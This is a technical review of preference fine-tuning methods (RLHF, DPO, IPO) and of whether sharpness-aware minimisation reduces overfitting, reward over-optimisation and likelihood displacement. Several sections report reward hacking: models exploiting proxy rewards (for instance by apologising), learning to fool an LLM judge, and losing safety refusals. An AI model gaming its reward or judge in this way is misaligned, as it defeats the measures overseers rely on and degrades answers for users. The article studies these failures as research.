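# Sharpness-aware training in preference fine-tuning of language models: does it reduce overfitting and over-optimisation?

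## Preference fine-tuning and the ways it degrades a model

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect judgements, from people or from another AI model, about which of two answers to a prompt is better, and they adjust the model to favour the better kind of answer. A well-known weakness of this procedure is that past some point the answers get worse while the score that training maximises keeps improving. Some researchers have tried to counter this with sharpness-aware training, which steers the model towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the loss. The experiments so far suggest that this reduces the damage for particular methods in particular settings. They do not establish that flatness itself produces the gains, and since they measure different kinds of damage, success against one kind is weak evidence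 about the others.

### From preference pairs to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train a pretrained model on high-quality example answers. The result usually serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, from which they later measure how far further training has moved the model. Next they sample two answers to each prompt $x$ and ask a judge to choose between them. The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$.

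To turn choices into numbers, one assumes that every answer has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. A reward model is a network that learns to output these rewards. Developers fit it by minimising the Bradley-Terry (BT) loss, which is the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs.

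In the third phase the language model $\pi$ generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score well. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the mean score of a group of answers to the same prompt. The usual objective adds a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

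The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the trained model than under the supervised model. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the supervised model, whose answers were used to train the reward model, because the reward model's scores are most reliable on similar answers. It also stops the trained model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

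The objective has an exact solution. The best model takes each answer's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of 0.3 multiplies an answer's odds by about 20. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer.

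Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets round this by solving the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can minimise directly on the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

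Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling. The language model defines an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin between the implicit rewards of $y_w$ and $y_l$. Each update pushes the likelihood of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down. The push is strong when the model ranks the pair wrongly and weakens as the margin widens.

Both routes remain in use. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can use the result of the check as the reward. Open-ended tasks have no such check, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still uses a preference reward model as the main reward for them.

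### Overfitting to the preference data

A model overfits when its loss on the training pairs keeps falling while its loss on held-out pairs rises. Suppose four people in five would choose answer A over answer B, and the dataset contains a single comparison of the two, which A won. The correct reward margin is $\log 4$, about 1.4. At that margin, the training loss on the pair is 0.22 and the expected loss on fresh judgements is 0.50. If training widens the margin to 10, the training loss drops to almost zero, but the expected loss on fresh judgements rises to 2.0, because one judge in five will still pick B and the model now gives that choice almost no probability.

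DPO has no built-in limit on how far it widens the reward gap between preferred and rejected answers. If A always beats B in the data, the Bradley-Terry model can match that certainty only with an infinite reward gap. The formula for $\pi^*$ then gives B zero probability whatever $\beta$ is, so the coefficient meant to hold the model near its reference has no effect. When a dataset compares each pair of answers only once, one answer in every pair appears certain to win.

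This argument is the starting point of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates it with a further point: the separate reward model was itself a source of regularisation, and DPO threw it away. A reward network in practice hands out finite scores, so a KL penalty applied afterwards still has something to bite on. IPO puts a limit back by changing the loss to a squared error,

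$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right],$$

which penalises a margin that is too wide as well as one that is too narrow. If the reference model is indifferent between A and B, IPO with $\beta = 1$ settles at odds of about 1.6 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ at about 148 to 1. DPO's optimum is infinite odds in both cases.

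It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The argument concerns the optimum, but DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so a short training run ends with the margin far from infinite. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that the direct demonstration used a synthetic bandit problem, a task of choosing among fixed actions, in which DPO could overfit and IPO could avoid overfitting.

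### Over-optimisation of a proxy reward

A model can fit its preference data well and still give poor answers, because the reward it maximises is only a proxy for the quality people want. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward, a better measure that stands in for true quality, falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes, for example, a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A language model trained against such scores can raise its reward by apologising, without improving its answers.

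Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then trained GPT-3-series models against the proxies and tracked both scores. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

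$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants (the paper uses α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold reward is $b\,d^*$. The curve returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and nearly the same $a$, so their peak came later and higher. For best-of-$n$ sampling, where one draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the law was $R(d) = d(a - bd)$, with its peak at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues proposed that second formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, which makes it a genuine prediction.

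Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within the range that the labellers saw, but the proxy keeps rewarding length well beyond it. Well-behaved random noise in the proxy would not by itself cause a fall, because selecting on the proxy would still slowly raise the gold reward. Gao and colleagues' setting leaves out another source of error, the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

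Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$ each. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As KL increased, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a weak KL constraint did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B model degraded almost immediately, while the 6.9B model under IPO showed little or no decline. Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but a plain quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the results are weak evidence for the curve's exact shape.

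They attribute this to preference pairs leaving most of the model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, and the dataset prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ once and $y_2$ to $y_1$ once. The DPO loss is minimised whenever the trained model also gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) satisfy this, but so, in the limit, do (0, 0, 1), which put all the probability on an answer that nobody judged.

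This failure should be distinguished from overfitting because, in the same experiments, neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs had much relation to the win rate across checkpoints. A lower held-out preference loss is therefore poor evidence of better answers.

Later work has tested what the KL penalty contributes and extended the scaling laws. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output, which needs no reference model. On the same summarisation task, every run of the 2.8B model with this bonus over-optimised and failed to beat the supervised model, even at low learning rates. Runs with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate ten to twenty times higher. Oddly, the 1B and 6.9B models did better than the 2.8B model, but this may be chance because each configuration was run with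 only one random seed.

Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with spread $s$, and the gain $\Delta$ over the reference model obeys

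$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data: ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. They tested the square-root-of-logarithm form with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99% of the variance. The theory accounts for the rise and for the ceiling. It does not account for the fall, since in the construction that comes close to the bound a larger KL budget never ruins the gain.

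Over-optimisation also appears when the proxy is another language model acting as judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answers. The model still learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed.

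### Drift from the reference model

Drift is the distance between the trained model and the reference model, usually measured as KL divergence. Some drift is necessary because the model cannot learn without changing. Whether a given amount is harmful depends on which responses became more or less likely, which KL divergence does not show.

Gao and colleagues point out that a model can move far from its reference model in KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, and that a small, targeted change can transform its behaviour while adding very little KL. Suppose the reference model opens its answers with "Certainly" half the time and "Of course" the other half, and the trained model always writes "Certainly". The KL divergence is 0.69 nats, and the change is harmless. Now suppose instead that the reference model complies with a dangerous request once in a thousand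 tries and the trained model once in twenty, with nothing else changed. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats.

Methods also differ greatly in how much KL they use. Best-of-$n$ sampling searches close to the reference model, reaching only about 6 nats even at $n = 1{,}000$, whereas reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same gain. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. This also applies to any claim that a new training method is better because it "drifts less".

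### Falling probability of the preferred answers

The DPO loss depends on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and the rejected answer, so it can decrease even when both become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

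Their simplest experiments use a single prompt and one-word answers. A model reads a statement and says whether it agrees, and DPO trains it to prefer "No" to "Never". In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, at the lowest point of training, and among the words that gained was "Yes". Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors by which a model represents its output words. Training pushes along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Much of what the two words share cancels in that subtraction, and what is left may point towards words of unrelated or opposite meaning. (Other work traces the fall to the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an already unlikely answer feeds the model's current favourite.)

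The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each generate two answers per request, and used DPO to train each model on its own pairs to prefer refusals. On the training prompts, the share of requests refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell similarly on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the models were mostly learning to prefer one refusal over a similar one, as in the example of "No" and "Never".

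The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is meant to identify the preference pairs that make a model's preferred answers less probable during training. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the preferred answer and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one. The score is $\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$, and it is high when the model represents the two answers alike. When models were trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the sets with higher scores always produced larger falls in preferred-answer probability. An earlier proposed measure, how much of the text differs between the two answers, did not predict these falls. DPO on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates, whereas DPO on the full dataset lowered them.

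Displacement is often harmless, however. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reference model has usually been trained on the preferred answers, so their average log-probability falls almost by definition as the model moves away from it. In their summarisation runs, win rates first improved as that log-probability fell and declined only later. Razin and colleagues also accept that displacement is probably benign in much ordinary instruction training. A fall in log-probability is a reason to check what the model now generates in place of the preferred answer.

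### What the usual remedies do and cost

The KL penalty keeps the model where the proxy is still accurate, but Ackermann and colleagues object that it slows training and limits what the model can learn, and some recent developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping: at any given KL, the gold reward was the same with or without it, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Early stopping takes little effort only if developers know when the model's quality peaks. The proxy reward does not show this, and the DPO loss is hardly better, so developers must collect fresh judgements of one checkpoint after another. Filtering the data by CHES score takes one pass of the model over the dataset but discards most of the pairs. In the refusal experiments, the benefit held when Razin and colleagues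 kept up to 15% of the pairs and disappeared when they kept more. They also added ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers to the loss, which prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. IPO's squared error bounds the margin but sets the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that this amplifies the signal from pairs that barely differ and dampens it for pairs where one answer is plainly better. The bound also applies only to the ratio between the two answers, and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that each answer's own probability can still move far from the reference. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement under IPO as well.

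## What sharpness is and how training can reduce it

Sharpness-aware methods change the update step, whereas the remedies above change the data, the loss function or the length of training. A large model can fit its training data about equally well with many parameter settings. Sharpness-aware methods push training towards settings in flat regions of the loss, in the hope that these settings will do better on new data.

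### Three measures of sharpness

The loss $L(w)$ is like the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the model's parameters $w$. The gradient $g = \nabla L(w)$ is the vector of slopes along each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length $|g|$ is the slope in that direction. Ordinary gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

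The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. After a small move $\delta$, the gradient changes from $g$ to about $g + H\delta$. If the move is along an eigenvector of $H$, the gradient changes only along that same direction. The change per unit of distance is the eigenvalue $\lambda$, which is the curvature in that direction. For example, the bowl $f(x,y) = (10x^2 + y^2)/2$ rises steeply along $x$, where the eigenvalue is 10, and gently along $y$, where it is 1.

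The most direct measure of sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters:

$$S_\rho(w) = \max_{|\delta|\le\rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w).$$

Another measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\lambda_{\max}$, which gives the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace of the Hessian, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so it reflects curvature in every direction. At a minimum, where the gradient is zero, the worst-case rise in loss is about $\rho^2\lambda_{\max}/2$. The average rise over random directions is about $\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/2D$ for a model with $D$ parameters. At the bottom of the example bowl, with $\rho = 0.1$, the worst-case rise is 0.05 and the average rise is 0.0275.

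*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) proves that the choice of penalty determines which measure of sharpness training reduces. Among solutions that all minimise the loss, a small penalty on the worst-case rise favours the one with the smallest $\lambda_{\max}$, and a small penalty on the average rise favours the one with the smallest trace. The two measures can rank solutions differently. A bowl with curvatures 6 and 6 has a smaller $\lambda_{\max}$ than one with curvatures 10 and 1, but a larger trace. A claim that a method finds "flatter" solutions is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified.

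A flat solution might do better on new data because the minimum of the loss on new data is in a slightly different place from the minimum of the training loss. If the minimum shifts by 0.1 along a direction of curvature 10, the trained model's loss on new data is 0.05 above the minimum. Along a direction of curvature 1, it is only 0.005 above. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) give a formal version of this argument in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. With high probability over the choice of training set, the expected loss on new data is at most the highest training loss within distance $\rho$ of the model's weights $w$, plus a term that grows with $|w|^2/\rho^2$. This is only an upper bound, so a sharp solution may still generalise well.

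### Sharpness-Aware Minimization

If the highest loss in the neighbourhood limits the loss on new data, one can try to minimise it directly. Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) starts from this objective:

$$\min_w\ \max_{|\delta|\le\rho} L(w+\delta).$$

Solving the inner problem exactly at every step would be far too slow, so Foret and colleagues approximate the loss near $w$ by a straight slope, $L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + g\cdot\delta$. On a slope, the highest point within reach lies directly uphill at the full distance allowed:

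$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{g}{|g|}.$$

The next task is to differentiate $L(w+\delta^*)$. Since $\delta^*$ itself depends on $w$, the chain rule produces an extra term that contains the Hessian. Foret and colleagues drop it, which leaves the update

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w + \rho\,\frac{g}{|g|}\right).$$

Each step of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes the gradient on a batch of data, moves the parameters uphill by $\rho$ and computes the gradient again there. It then returns to the starting point and descends using the second gradient. The second forward and backward pass roughly doubles the computation. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, treat this added computation as the main practical obstacle to SAM in DPO and perturb only the output layer, a variant called logits-SAM.

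Foret and colleagues first tested SAM on image classification. For a fair comparison on the CIFAR benchmarks, they let ordinary training run for up to twice as many passes through the data. SAM still reduced the error of one standard network on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. On ImageNet, extending the training of a 101-layer network from 200 to 400 passes led to overfitting without SAM, and test error rose from 20.9% to 22.3%. With SAM, it fell from 19.4% to 19.0%. When they replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, test accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 93.4% with SAM. Preference data also contain wrong labels, although human judges' errors are probably less random than these.

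The solutions found with SAM were flatter, at least by one measure. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, $\lambda_{\max}$ at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

### What the second gradient adds

A Taylor expansion shows how the perturbed gradient differs from the ordinary one. Since a move $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, the move $\delta^*$ gives

$$\nabla L(w+\delta^*) \approx g + \rho\,\frac{Hg}{|g|}.$$

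Multiplying by $H$ scales each part of the gradient in proportion to the curvature in its direction. Sharpness-aware training therefore multiplies the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 + \rho\lambda/|g|$.

In the example bowl, the gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(10, 1)$, with length about 10.05. With $\rho = 0.1$, the uphill move leads to $(1.0995, 1.00995)$, where the gradient is about $(10.995, 1.010)$. SAM therefore makes the step about 10% larger along the steep direction and 1% larger along the flat direction. The effect grows near the minimum because the perturbation always has length $\rho$, however small the gradient. At $(0.01, 0.01)$, the same $\rho$ multiplies the steep component of the step by about 11 and the flat one by about 2.

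A bowl like this one has the same curvature everywhere, so no method can find a flatter part of it. SAM can reduce sharpness in a valley whose width varies. Wen and colleagues use a loss of the form $F_1(a,b)\,c^2 + F_2(a,b)\,d^2$, where $F_1$ is larger than $F_2$. The loss is zero wherever $c = d = 0$, so the valley floor is a plane, and $F_1$ and $F_2$ set how steep the walls are at each point on it. Ordinary gradient descent stops when it reaches the floor, because the slopes along $a$ and $b$ are zero when $c$ and $d$ are zero. SAM measures the slope a distance $\rho$ up the wall, where the loss still depends on $a$ and $b$, so training continues along the floor towards less steep walls.

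The batch size determines which kind of sharpness SAM reduces. Wen and colleagues prove that SAM minimises $\lambda_{\max}$ when every step uses all the data, and the trace when every step uses a single example. Both results assume small $\rho$, small learning rates, and minimisers that form a connected surface like the valley floor. They also depend on the gradient gradually lining up with the steepest direction, which may not happen with the medium-sized batches that practitioners use.

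SAM apparently works in part because of its approximations. When Foret and colleagues restored the Hessian term that they had dropped, performance got worse, and the same analysis may explain why. With that term restored, the method is plain gradient descent on the loss at the uphill point. Wen and colleagues show that this favours solutions where the smallest *non-zero* eigenvalue of the Hessian is as low as possible, so it flattens the direction that is already the flattest of the curved ones.

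### Penalising the gradient

Gradient regularisation (GR) reaches nearly the same update from a different objective. It adds the squared length of the gradient to the loss:

$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,|\nabla L(w)|^2.$$

The gradient of the added term is $\gamma Hg$, so each step follows $g + \gamma Hg$. To first order, this is SAM's update with $\gamma$ in place of $\rho/|g|$. *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) penalises the gradient's length instead of its square, which matches SAM more closely because the gradient of $\rho\,|\nabla L|$ is exactly $\rho Hg/|g|$. With the squared penalty, the multiplier on each component stays at $1+\gamma\lambda$ as training converges, whereas SAM's multiplier grows.

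The idea of penalising gradients came partly from a study of ordinary training. In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) found that gradient descent already penalises paths with large gradients because it moves in steps of finite size. They calculated the strength of this effect and showed that adding the same penalty explicitly can increase it.

Computing $Hg$ by differentiating the gradient a second time is expensive. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, count about $9L$ matrix multiplications for a network of $L$ layers, against $3L$ for an ordinary gradient. A finite difference needs only $6L$. One computes $g_1 = \nabla L(w)$, moves uphill to $w + \varepsilon g_1$, computes the gradient $g_2$ there, and uses

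$$Hg_1 \approx \frac{g_2 - g_1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The combined gradient for the update is then

$$g_{\text{comb}} = g_1 + \gamma\,\frac{g_2-g_1}{\varepsilon} = \left(1-\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\right)g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,g_2.$$

In the example bowl with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the uphill point is $(1.1, 1.01)$ and $g_2$ is $(11, 1.01)$. The finite difference is $(100, 1)$, which equals $Hg_1$ exactly because the loss is quadratic. With $\gamma = 0.005$, the combined gradient is $(10.5, 1.005)$, halfway between $g_1$ and $g_2$.

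When $\gamma = \varepsilon$, the first term disappears and $g_{\text{comb}} = g_2$. This is SAM without normalisation, so the uphill move has length $\varepsilon|g_1|$ instead of a fixed $\rho$. Also resetting $\varepsilon$ to $\rho/|g_1|$ at every step gives SAM itself. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) writes the mixture as $(1-\alpha)g_1 + \alpha g_2$ and penalises only a few chosen layers to try to avoid most of the doubling in computation.

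The size of the uphill move, $\varepsilon$, also affects test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Karakida and colleagues found that fairly large moves of around $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gave higher test accuracy than exact differentiation, even though a tiny $\varepsilon$ gives a more accurate value of $Hg$. A larger move averages the curvature over a stretch of the landscape, and this strengthened a bias towards sparse solutions in a simplified network that they could solve mathematically. Their best CIFAR-10 settings were close to $\gamma = \varepsilon$, the SAM case, but the best settings for the simplified network were not.

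Ackermann and colleagues apply this finite difference to RLHF. Their update formula multiplies it by $\gamma/2$ instead of the $\gamma$ used by Karakida and colleagues, so the same value of $\gamma$ gives half the regularisation.

### Early gains in fine-tuning language models

Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021) first made the case for trying SAM on language models, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*. They fine-tuned four sizes of T5, a family of pretrained text-to-text models, with and without SAM on standard tests of language understanding and question answering. To save time, they computed the uphill move from a quarter of each batch, which reduced the extra computation from about 100% to about 25%. The scores below are for SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, with all the training data and with a random 5% of it.

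| T5 model | All data, no SAM | All data, SAM | 5% of data, no SAM | 5% of data, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (77 million parameters) | 67.7 | 68.4 | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| Base (250 million) | 75.3 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 56.7 |
| Large (800 million) | 84.3 | 84.6 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| XL (3 billion) | 87.2 | 89.1 | 75.9 | 77.0 |

SAM raised the overall score in every row. Bahri and colleagues stress that the gains were often largest when data were scarce, and for the Base model the relative gain rose from 4.2% to 7.2%. But the gain shrank for the XL model, and on question answering the relative gain peaked when they kept about 20% of the data.

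Bahri and colleagues had the resources for only one run per setting, and they reported the best checkpoint separately for each task and metric. Differences of a few tenths of a point, such as the Large model's gain on the full data, could easily be due to chance. The Base model's gain is more convincing because every value of $\rho$ they tried, from 0.02 to 0.4, beat training without SAM.

Like the T5 experiments, preference fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model using a limited dataset. But the T5 tasks had correct answers, and the gain was in accuracy on held-out questions, which is evidence about overfitting. The experiments involved no proxy reward that a model could exploit, and they did not measure drift or the probability of preferred answers.

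### Why ordinary SAM failed in pretraining

Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, obtained a much less encouraging result when they trained language models from scratch on web text. SAM ended with a higher validation loss than AdamW, the standard optimiser, despite using twice the computation per step. After 10,000 training steps, the loss was 3.59 with SAM and 3.57 with AdamW for a model of 24 million parameters, and 3.29 and 3.28 for one of 118 million. These gaps are small, but results varied between random seeds only around the fourth decimal place. The smallest radius they tried for SAM worked best, though still worse than AdamW, and the loss rose quickly at larger radii.

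Their explanation is that a language model can lower its sharpness in two ways, only one of which is useful. The model turns its parameters into logits, one raw score for each possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities $p$. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product,

$$\nabla L(w) = J(w)^{\top}\,\big(p(w) - y\big),$$

where $J$ describes how the logits respond to the parameters and $y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Training can shrink this product's sensitivity to perturbation by making the function from parameters to logits smoother, which Singh and colleagues call the functional path. Or it can work through the probabilities, the logit path.

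A model can become "flatter" by becoming overconfident. The logit path's share of the Hessian contains the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain, whether it is right or wrong. With two possible tokens, the relevant factor is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when it gives one token a probability of 99%.

Singh and colleagues measured how much each path contributed to the sharpness term in models trained with AdamW. In image classifiers, the two paths contributed about equally for most of training, but in language models the logit path accounted for nearly all of the term. The two paths also tended to oppose each other, so following the combined direction did little for the functional path and sometimes worked against it.

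Functional-SAM removes the logit path from the update. It evaluates $J$ at the perturbed parameters, as SAM does, but keeps the error $p - y$ from the original parameters:

$$g_{\text{func}} = J(w+\delta^*)^{\top}\,\big(p(w) - y\big).$$

Functional-SAM requires the same amount of computation as SAM. Singh and colleagues combined it with preconditioning, which rescales the uphill move in the same way that AdamW rescales each parameter's update, according to the size of its recent gradients. At 24 million parameters, the combination reached a loss of 3.53, compared with 3.57 for AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, it reached 3.05, compared with 3.08. All methods ran for the same number of steps, so Functional-SAM used about twice as much computation as AdamW, and the comparison does not establish that it would do better with equal computation.

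Singh and colleagues also measured the sharpness of the final solutions for the 24-million-parameter model, this time after a training run matched in length to the model's size.

| Method | Validation loss | $\lambda_{\max}$ | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

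SAM reached by far the smallest $\lambda_{\max}$ but the worst loss. The trace is a somewhat better guide to loss, since it ranks the three sharpness-aware methods correctly, but it wrongly ranks SAM ahead of AdamW.

These results may not carry over to fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues call the T5 experiments the main success of SAM in language, and note that fine-tuning moves the parameters much less. However, the overconfidence shortcut also exists in DPO. The curvature of the DPO loss with respect to the reward margin $m$ is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$. In the earlier example of a pair on which four people in five agree, the curvature is 0.16 at the correct margin of $\log 4$ and about 0.00005 at the overfitted margin of 10. A DPO-trained model can therefore have low sharpness and still be overfitted in the way that sharpness-aware training is supposed to prevent.

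## Why DPO can make preferred answers less likely, and what SAM changes

The theoretical case for using SAM in DPO rests on likelihood displacement rather than overfitting. Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of preferred answers, which in some experiments undid a model's safety training. Luo and colleagues argue that SAM counteracts it. They build on Ren and Sutherland (2024), whose *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* traces the fall to the half of the DPO loss that pushes rejected answers down and calls this mechanism the squeezing effect. Luo and colleagues use the two names interchangeably, but the fall and its proposed cause are worth keeping separate, because a preferred answer can also lose probability for other reasons.

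### The squeezing effect

A language model converts the logits $z_i$ of the possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit rises can still become less likely if other logits rise more.

Supervised training raises the probability of token $k$ by minimising $-\log p_k$. The gradient with respect to the logits is the residual $g = p - y$, where $y$ is 1 for token $k$ and 0 for the rest. A descent step of size $s$ changes the logits by $-sg$, which raises the logit of $k$ by $s(1-p_k)$ and lowers every other logit $i$ by $s\,p_i$.

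DPO does the reverse to each token $k$ of a rejected answer. It changes the logits by $+sg$, so the logit of $k$ falls by $s(1-p_k)$ and the logit of every other token $i$ rises by $s\,p_i$. The other tokens that were already likely get the largest increases.

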